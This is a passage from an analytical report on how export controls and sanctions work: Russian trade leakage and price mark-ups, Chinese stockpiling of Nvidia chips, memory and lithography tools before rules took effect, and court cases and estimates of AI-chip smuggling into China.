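The standard method gave a fall of only 38% from the same data. The estimate of 58% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 78%. One reason for the imprecision may be that two groups of sanctions, each with a single start and end year, supply 57% of the observations from years with sanctions in force.

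The effect may appear to strengthen after five years partly because short sanctions have dropped out of the sample by then, leaving only long ones. But Kwon and colleagues found no significant difference between long and short sanctions while they were in force, so this probably doesn't fully explain the strengthening. Contracts running out and the target's equipment wearing out would also produce a gradual effect.

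Kwon and colleagues found that trade recovered within a year on average, but it rose above its old level only after sanctions of six years or less and showed little sign of returning after longer ones. If chips follow the same pattern, American chipmakers that regain access after more than six years of controls may find that their customers have settled on Chinese suppliers. The controls on Huawei reached six years in 2025, and those on China will do so in October 2028. The pattern may well be weaker for AI chips, because buyers in the earlier cases rarely had so few good alternatives. Recoveries were also stronger when both countries had belonged to the World Trade Organization, as China and the United States do.

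Kwon and colleagues found no sign that trade changed in advance of sanctions, but this doesn't rule out stockpiling of particular goods, because they used yearly totals for all goods together. A company that buys a year's supply of chips in the month before a rule takes effect, as Chinese buyers have done, barely changes such a total. Detecting these purchases requires monthly figures for single products or the accounts of the companies involved.

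### Russia's trade with senders and with everyone else

Russia has been under sweeping export bans since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and researchers have measured the effects closely. The usual test of success, whether the target changes its policy, is of little use here. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan et al., 2024) reports that scholars expected the sanctions to have serious economic effects without making Russia withdraw. The sanctions have done better at denying Russia resources. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) finds that they have limited the money and technology Russia needs for the war and raised its costs, and that there is still room to tighten them.

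Using a gravity model, Yalcin and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2023 the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 had cut Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 24% relative to its trade with other countries. This is smaller than the 58% for complete bans, as expected, since the sanctions on Russia were partial. The estimate covers only two years, so it may understate the eventual loss if the effect of sanctions builds over five years.

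Around this average, the effect varied widely among countries that were nominally enforcing similar rules. American and Canadian sanctions cut trade most, and British and Japanese sanctions cut it least among the major senders. Effects varied even within the European Union, which adopts its sanctions jointly. Trade fell most for Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland, and least for countries such as Malta, Estonia and Latvia. The controls on chipmaking equipment also depend on several governments, so their effects may differ by country even if the governments adopt a common list.

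Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey rose by more than one would expect if buyers were simply looking for new sellers. Yalcin and colleagues infer that trading directly with these countries became cheaper, and think the gain might outweigh Russia's losses from the sanctions. They urge caution because wartime trade figures are unreliable and the estimates are relative. If they are right, some of the leakage consists of lasting new trade relationships that no Western enforcement agency can end.

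### What Russia pays for controlled goods

Russia's customs data have not been fully available since 2023, so researchers now rely mostly on its trading partners' export records. KSE Institute (2026), a research centre in Kyiv, uses these records to follow goods on the common high-priority list, which covers the items that sanctioning governments most want to keep out of Russian weapons. Electronic components are prominent on the list. The institute combines figures from the United Nations trade database with monthly Chinese customs data for 2025. The coverage is wide, but it depends on countries reporting exports they may prefer to hide.

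Trade figures in dollars can mislead, because they rise when prices rise. *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) therefore examines the prices of goods on the list. Russia pays China more for these goods than other importers do, and the premium has grown along with China's share of the supply. One possible explanation is market power, since a buyer with few other sellers has to accept the price. Another is that the threat of penalties may have driven some sellers away and led the rest to charge more, which would raise both the premium and China's share.

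The most detailed figures come from a study by Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola at the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), Chinese exporters charged Russia 87% more on average for export-controlled goods in 2024 than in 2021, while prices of similar goods for other countries rose only 9%. The study covers machinery and mechanical devices, not chips, according to Charter97 (2025), a Belarusian news site.

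This mark-up works like a tax. Suppose a machine cost every buyer $1 million in 2021. By 2024, other buyers paid $1.09 million and Russia paid $1.87 million, a difference equivalent to a 72% tariff. A budget of $100 million bought about 92 machines for another country and about 53 for Russia, or 42% fewer. The extra money goes to Chinese exporters instead of a government, so the sanctions move money from Russia to China.

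The estimated mark-up on sanctioned goods depends on the comparison. Fortune (2025), citing the same study, reports that sanctioned products cost 40% more than others, so a fixed budget would buy 29% less. It also reports that Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose 25% to 55% relative to those of other exports. Russian buyers who went to Turkey to avoid the Chinese mark-up therefore paid a mark-up there as well.

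In some product lines, the whole increase in the value of Chinese sales to Russia came from higher prices. The price of tapered roller bearings, for example, nearly quadrupled. An analyst looking only at dollar values would conclude that Chinese suppliers were replacing Western ones, when they might be shipping no more goods than before. Similarly, a rise in the value of chip exports to a third country may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

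Customs prices are averages, usually the value of a shipment divided by its weight or the number of items. If Russia switched to better bearings, the average would rise even without a mark-up. The comparison with Chinese exports to other countries accounts for the general trend towards better products, but not for a change in what Russia alone was buying. Quality is unlikely to explain most of a difference as large as 87% against 9%, but it could explain some.

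### Goods lost in transit

The best-documented evasion route runs through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which share a customs union with Russia, so goods that reach them can continue to Russia with few checks. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) showed that EU exports to these countries rose as direct exports to Russia collapsed. A later version, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), tracks monthly EU and British exports from January 2017 to December 2023. It separates the 2,182 categories of goods at least partly covered by sanctions from the rest.

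The design simultaneously tests whether exports to a country changed after March 2022, whether they changed more than exports to the rest of the world, and whether the extra change was larger for sanctioned goods. The last comparison matters because trade with Armenia could have grown sharply for reasons other than evasion, such as Russian emigrants spending money there. Such spending would raise sales of all sorts of goods, whereas evasion should mostly raise sales of goods that Russia can no longer buy directly.

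Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 20% to 45% relative to other goods. There was no such difference before the war. New routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

Many of the goods never reached their declared destinations. European goods bound for Kazakhstan often travel overland through Russia, and the sanctions at first allowed this. Chupilkin and colleagues compared the exports that exporters reported with the imports that destinations reported. If Austria records exports of a product to Armenia and Armenia records no matching import, the goods have probably stayed in Russia. Such missing goods made up around half of the unusual increase in exports to the three countries in 2022 and 2023.

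Evaders could also have mislabelled goods. For example, dental x-ray machines were not under sanctions, but x-ray machines for non-medical uses were, and the two have neighbouring customs codes. Chupilkin and colleagues found some signs of mislabelling, but it seems to have mattered much less than false destinations.

In total, the rerouting made up for only about a tenth of the lost direct exports of sanctioned goods from the EU and Britain. The share was much higher for hundreds of products. The total leaves out goods that went through hubs outside the customs union and goods that Russia bought from other countries. Exports from China and Turkey to Russia began to rise above their earlier trend in the middle of 2022, and often rose more for sanctioned goods. Chupilkin and colleagues judge that this switch to other suppliers did more than rerouting to replace the lost exports.

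The EU banned the transit of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, through Russia in February 2023, and extended the ban to industrial goods in June. The gap had existed since the first sanctions, so the response lag for dual-use goods was about a year. BIS took about as long to restrict the A800 and H800. Evaders began exploiting the European gap after two to four months, which left them most of a year before the dual-use ban.

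After the February ban, the missing trade declined somewhat for dual-use goods relative to other goods. Chupilkin and colleagues think traders also feared penalties on intermediaries. Goods still reached Russia by other routes, however. According to the Odessa Journal, a report by a Washington think tank found that shipments to Russia of priority goods such as capacitors and transceivers from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased significantly in 2025.

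### From bearings to AI chips

Russia's weapons makers mostly need cheap parts in limited numbers. A capacitor or microchip for a missile may cost a few dollars, and a trader can send thousands in one parcel under a vague description. Because these parts make up a tiny share of a weapon's cost, factories will readily pay two or three times the normal price, so large mark-ups do little to constrain them.

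A modern Nvidia server rack holds 72 AI chips, weighs more than a tonne and costs millions of dollars. A frontier training run needs hundreds of these racks, along with a suitable building, power and technical support. Chupilkin and colleagues found that rerouting was significantly less common for products that depend on trade finance, such as bank guarantees of payment. Orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars usually need a bank, so enforcers can look for rerouting at banks too.

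Large-scale evasion does happen. Smuggled chips account for about a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China, and the purchases at issue in the Megaspeed case ran to billions of dollars. Large items are hard to hide, so smugglers use a plausible company instead of a false label. Comparing export and import records, as Chupilkin and colleagues did, can detect chips that never reach their declared destination, but not chips that arrive in Malaysia, appear in its import statistics and then leave unrecorded.

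Chips are a large part of what AI developers spend, so a mark-up reduces the compute they can buy by a much larger share than it reduces a missile factory's output. A developer that paid the 72% premium Russia paid for machinery would get 1/1.72 = 58% of the chips that an unrestricted rival gets with the same budget. In the stock-and-flow model used earlier, the resulting delay is ln 1.72 / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth of the compute that a frontier run needs. For a g between 3.3 and 5, that is four to five and a half months. If chips are only half of the total cost and other prices are unchanged, the delay falls to between two and three months.

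This delay does not grow as long as the mark-up stays the same and the developer's budget keeps pace with its rivals'. A control that only raises chip prices therefore sets a developer back by a fixed amount of time, which a rich company or a government can make up by spending more. A control that limits how many chips are available at any price puts the developer further behind every year. Most real controls do some of both, and the price of the last available chip rises until demand matches supply.

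A mark-up measures how much harder a restricted good is to get than an unrestricted one, whether the good is a roller bearing or an H100, but it is a poor measure of how much gets through. A high mark-up can mean that few chips are getting through, or that many are and demand is enormous. A falling mark-up might come from better smuggling, or from buyers switching to rented chips or Huawei's. The clearest evidence is a sudden change in the mark-up just after a new rule, when demand has had little time to change. Prices are also easier to compare for AI chips than for machinery, since an H100 is the same product in Shenzhen and in Singapore.

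The Russian evidence on replacements applies least well to chip controls. Russia could turn to China, the world's largest manufacturer, which makes most of the ordinary components and machines that the sanctions covered. China has no comparable foreign supplier of AI chips and has to rely on its own industry, which may become more inventive under pressure but still makes only a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia sells. In this respect, chip controls should restrict China more than the sanctions have restricted Russia. They would lose much of that advantage if a large supplier outside American control appeared, as happened with supercomputer parts in the 1990s, or if Washington licensed sales on a large scale.

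## Company accounts and trade data on stockpiling

Suppliers' quarterly accounts and monthly customs figures for single products can reveal stockpiling that yearly trade totals hide. Since 2022 they have shown heavy Chinese buying before most of the important controls, but they give much less information about how long the extra supplies lasted.

### How buyers get time

Governments rarely restrict a product without warning. Officials consult suppliers, journalists hear about the plan, and the published rule may give suppliers some weeks to comply. RAND notes that the press reported the plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in July 2024, five months before the rule. It thinks China probably used the delay to buy enough memory to keep making its own AI chips for a while.

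Export controls take longer when they require negotiations with allies. The United States restricted its own chipmaking tools in October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies make tools that American firms do not, above all lithography machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments did not agree to follow until January 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, and ASML could still deliver some machines under existing licences until the end of the year. Chinese chipmakers therefore had up to 15 months to buy these tools.

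When chips just below a control threshold remain legal to sell, buyers can guess that officials will close the gap and stockpile before they do. According to RAND, the Commerce Department realised about a month after the October 2022 rule that it had made a mistake, but Nvidia's H800, which fell below the threshold, stayed on sale for most of another year.

The value of a stockpile depends on the product. An AI chip does useful work for several years, so buying it early adds to the stock of compute. Each stack of HBM goes into one chip, so a stockpile of memory runs out as chips are made. A lithography machine can make chips for a decade or more, so one that arrives just before a deadline raises output long afterward.

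### Orders for the A800 and H800

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. The first batch was about four times the number of A100s used to train GPT-4, and the A800 has the same arithmetic speed as the A100.

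Much of the $4 billion order came too late to be delivered before the October 2023 rules took effect. The rules gave suppliers 30 days, and according to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders in that time when the government made the rules effective immediately for its chips.

According to Nvidia's accounts, China and a few other affected countries accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2023, or about $3 billion to $3.6 billion. In the next quarter their share fell to around 5%, or roughly $1 billion. It is harder to tell how much of the earlier revenue came from stockpiling, because AI companies everywhere were buying as many chips as Nvidia could make in 2023, and Chinese companies would have wanted A800s even if nobody had expected a new rule.

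### Chipmaking tools in 2023 and 2024

ASML's sales to China were €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. Chinese customers bought 8% of its machines by value in the first quarter of 2023 and 46% in the third, when the Dutch rules took effect. The share stayed between 39% and 49% for the next four quarters, then dropped to 27% in the fourth quarter of 2024.

The rush to beat the deadline is even clearer in customs data. In December 2023, the last month before the Dutch government withdrew some of ASML's licences, China imported about $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography equipment, according to Bloomberg, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

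China bought €11.7 billion more from ASML in 2023 and 2024 than it would have at the 2022 rate. The excess equals four years of purchases at that rate. This overstates the stockpile because sales in 2022 were unusually low. ASML had too few machines that year and filled less than half of its Chinese orders. It worked through the backlog when other customers postponed deliveries in 2023. Many of the machines were also older models suited to ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and Chinese factories were expanding production of those chips anyway. Stockpiling probably explains the timing of the purchases better than their total.

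### High-bandwidth memory

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and smaller Chinese firms had been stocking up on Samsung's HBM since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks per chip.

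AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as telling Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. At that rate, such a stockpile of memory would last eight years. Forecasters expect Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026. A 910C has about 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so that output would take about 1.1 million 910Cs a year, and the memory would last about a year and a half.

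Trade statistics cannot establish how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China has stockpiled, because customs codes generally group HBM with other memory, and stacks can also enter China already attached to another chip. AI Frontiers reported in July 2025 that most of the HBM in Huawei's AI processors was still coming from abroad, through purchases or smuggling.

### The H20

Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024, and China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). AI Frontiers puts China's legal imports of downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024 at around a million. The two figures are consistent if an H20 cost about $12,000.

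On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In its results for the quarter to 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales and a charge of $4.5 billion for H20s and components it no longer expected to sell. It had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s before the quarter ended. It also expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, according to Alpha Spread's *Q1-2026 Earnings Call* (2025), a summary of Nvidia's call with investors.

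These figures allow a rough conversion of the stockpile into time. The extra months of supply equal the purchases during the rush divided by the usual monthly purchases, minus the length of the rush:

extra months = purchases in the rush ÷ usual monthly purchases − months the rush lasted

Chinese buyers had taken about $13.3 billion of H20s before the quarter that began on 27 January 2025, or $1.1 billion a month if spread over the previous twelve months. In the next 2.4 months, before the licence requirement, they took $4.6 billion. That was 4.2 months of purchases at the earlier rate, so they gained 1.8 months of supply. The extra chips came to about $2 billion, or 24,000 H100 equivalents, slightly more than 1% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates was in China at the end of 2025.

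If the government had waited until the end of July, buyers would have received the other $10.5 billion, making $15.1 billion in six months. They would have gained 15.1 ÷ 1.1 − 6 = 7.7 months of supply. Imposing the control without notice therefore denied them about six months' worth. The orders were real, since The Information had reported in early April that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

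The usual rate is the least certain number here. If H20 deliveries did not pick up until the spring of 2024, it was about $1.5 billion a month, and the gains shrink to about three weeks and four months. Demand was also rising quickly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, so some of the extra buying was for immediate use.

### Why Nvidia's sales to China fell

China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 13% in the year to January 2025 to 9% in the next, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia's China revenue still rose slightly, from about $17 billion to $19 billion, because its total revenue grew from about $130 billion to $216 billion. However, its sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres collapsed.

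The table sets those sales beside what each government allowed at the time.

| Quarter ended | AI chips sold to China | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s | No licence needed until 9 April | No formal limit |
| July 2025 | No H20s | Licence required | No formal limit |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | Some licences granted | Officials discourage purchases |
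| July 2026 | H200s worth less than $0.9 billion | About ten buyers approved | Small quantities allowed |

Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter to July 2025. Sales fell to zero because of US export rules, as buyers were waiting with orders.

Although the US government began reviewing licences in late July, and some Chinese customers had received them by the time of Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August, Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were urging firms not to buy it. According to VectorShift's automated summary of the following quarter's results, large H20 orders never came because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

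Beijing's limits, rather than better Chinese chips, are the main reason that Chinese companies do not buy the Nvidia chips Washington has approved. If Chinese chips had become good enough, demand for Nvidia's would have weakened and their prices would have fallen. Instead, by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with the newer Blackwell chips.

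Rival chips still matter, especially for running models, which depends less on Nvidia's strengths. Mills reports that Chinese makers supplied 41% of China's AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Both governments' rules partly caused this shift. AsiaOne reports that Beijing wanted companies to save their H200s for training and run models on Chinese processors, which guarantees those processors a market.

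How much of Nvidia's lost revenue in China is due to American rules also depends on the baseline. Jensen Huang has estimated that China would be a $50 billion market each year if Nvidia could sell competitive products there. He was lobbying for looser rules, so the figure may be generous. But the newest chips would earn most of that money, and Washington doesn't allow Nvidia to sell them there. Compared with free trade, American rules remain the largest cause of the lost revenue.

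### How many H200s reached China in 2026

An H200 needs an American licence to be exported to China and separate Chinese permission to enter the mainland (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, 2026). By May 2026 Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). If all ten had the full allowance, the licences covered about a million chips.

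Deliveries were far smaller. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was then planning to approve fewer than 200,000 in total. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August, and by early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. This suggests that tens of thousands reached the mainland with both governments' permission.

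In its accounts for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) described its licences as covering "small amounts" of H200s and said it had made only a fraction of the shipments they allowed. Those shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter, or fewer than 30,000 H200s at about $30,000 a chip. The licences were also expensive to use, because the required inspection in the United States triggered a 25% tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to its customers.

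Many more chips seem to be just outside the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Beijing requires companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, and Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $18 billion. Very few had arrived by July, so Nvidia would have had to sell nearly all of them in the following quarter, when it reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Sales to China would then have jumped from under 1% of the total to about a sixth, under licences that the company had just called small. Some of the chips may have come through server makers or traders instead, or the count may be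 too high.

If the count is right, the stockpile equals a third of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates was in China at the end of 2025. The chips have already cleared US export controls, so a ban on new sales, such as the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act, would probably come too late to stop them. Beijing could release the chips within weeks.

Nvidia assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Chinese companies have turned to a weaker product that meets the export rules. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is about twice what China spent on H20s before the 2025 licence requirement. A card must score below 4,800 TPP to need no licence,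 so three million of them would add at most about 900,000 H100e. The companies may not receive all the cards they ordered, as happened to buyers of the A800 and the H20.

### Where the chips went and whether anyone uses them

Company accounts record who paid for chips, who may be in a different country from the chips themselves. Nvidia now assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters. Sales to a server maker based in Beijing therefore count as Chinese revenue even when the servers go to a data centre in Europe, and sales to a Taiwanese manufacturer count as Taiwanese revenue even when its servers go to China. Nvidia previously used billing addresses, which could be just as misleading. In the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%.

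The accounts also rarely name buyers. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 2025 report about $650 million of H20 sales to one unnamed customer outside China. Even a licence that names the buyer may reveal little about it. Mills describes a New York Times investigation into New Matrix, a Chinese firm that the Commerce Department had approved to buy H200s. The firm's office near Beijing appeared to be empty, and its owners had links to an investment fund on the Entity List.

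Chinese purchasing records can show who in China is buying chips, but not the route the chips took. On 21 October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, named a supplier for two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. EconoTimes notes that the record does not confirm delivery or show where the cards came from.

Sales figures don't show whether chips are in use. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned firms bought them for political reasons and managed their data centres badly. The controls may have encouraged this by convincing officials that AI chips were worth hoarding, though AI Frontiers considers the evidence weak. The 80% figure is hard to believe for the big internet companies, which have since ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards. Even if a smaller share is idle, sales figures overstate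 the compute that Chinese developers have now, and some of the stockpile remains available for a later shortage.

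## Court files and estimates of smuggling

Company accounts show who paid for a chip but often not where it went. Court files can show this for particular shipments, because investigators use messages, invoices and camera footage to trace servers from the factory to China. But court files cover only the schemes that investigators uncover, so any estimate of total smuggling depends on a guess about how much goes undetected.

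### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. The most senior is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which is not a defendant. The others are Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

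The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives the prosecutors' account. Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives of a company in South-East Asia order servers as if the company would use them itself. Supermicro sent many of the servers from the United States to Taiwan and then on to the buyer. The buyer had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

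The widely quoted $2.5 billion is what the buyer spent, and the amount that reached China is less certain. Epoch AI cites a passage in the indictment alleging that most of the servers went there, which would put the value of those servers between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

To hide the missing machines, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in places where the buyer claimed to store its servers. Supermicro's auditors saw some of them in August 2025, and the group used some again for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach serial-number stickers.

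Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea is good evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not settle how many servers reached China or whether Liaw took part.

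### Operation Gatekeeper

In a much smaller case that has gone further in court, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the investigation, which was run from Texas and called Operation Gatekeeper.

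Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen. They alleged that buyers in the network told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, and that workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

Most of the $160 million worth of chips probably never reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that did, based on the plea agreement. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $53 million, a third of the total.

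### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case may involve nearly as much compute as the Supermicro one, but courts have tested almost none of the claims about it. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, although some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Having Chinese customers would not by itself prove that Megaspeed smuggled chips, because renting chips to them in Malaysia was generally lawful at the time.

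The New York Times reported on Megaspeed's origins in November 2026. According to McGuire's summary, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, transferred ownership to a new Singaporean firm. The transfer came three weeks after Washington tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China. At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips.

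The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other suppliers after that. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that since February 2025 Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations in Megaspeed's server purchases.

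Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the company stands by its December 2025 statement that six months of inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations. In November 2026 Nvidia said that the claims of diversion had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". It did not explain why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June of that year.

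The case drew far more attention that month because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had acknowledged an intimate relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and had left Megaspeed in August 2025. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted.

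Huang told senators in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. His beliefs matter legally because a chipmaker is liable for a later diversion only if it had "knowledge" of the plan, and it may not avoid knowledge by ignoring warning signs. Senators repeatedly asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls his answers evasive.

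On 8 December prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed, helped arrange their shipment to China and used his own companies as a front (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). Shao is a fugitive. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is a defendant, and the department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

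### From allegations to an estimate

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started with a database of alleged diversions from court files and investigative journalism, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The entries add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

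Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up almost 90% of that total. The next largest entries, worth $250 million and $140 million, together match the $390 million of transactions in a Singapore fraud case. The smallest entry is six chips handled by a student.

Epoch AI then discounts the database for false or overstated allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also cuts the overall total by about a fifth for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have noticed. Its central estimate of that rate is about 25%.

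Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn values for each uncertain quantity, which produces the interval. Using the middle of each range gives a similar answer by hand:

- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = 55,000
- All other cases: 30,000
- Discount for inaccurate reporting: 191,000 × 0.8 = 153,000
- Undetected cases: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this part of the estimate, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

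The charges of 8 December suggest that the database may count some chips twice. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies with separate suppliers, but some of the chips in the Supermicro servers may also be among Megaspeed's missing chips. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro entry, the total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. But if front companies bought the servers and Megaspeed never recorded them as its own imports, there is no double counting, and Megaspeed may have handled more chips than the 136,000 that Bloomberg found.

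### The detection rate

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its estimate on other crimes, using detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other smuggled goods, because catching a repeat offender once can expose years of earlier deals. Its estimate ranges from 10% to 80%, although a note in its report gives the upper end as 60%.

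The table shows how the result of the simple calculation changes with the detection rate. The last column combines that result with Epoch AI's separate estimate of about 700,000 H100e from resellers in China. Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight but doesn't state how much, so the column assumes 60%.

| Detection rate | Estimate from diversions (H100e) | Combined with the reseller estimate (H100e) |
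|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 650,000 |
| 33% | 464,000 | 560,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 430,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 400,000 |

The combined estimate varies threefold, compared with eightfold for the estimate from diversions alone. Some of this stability is artificial, because both methods estimate the same quantity. If investigators had caught only a tenth of the smuggling, the reseller estimate should also be too low.

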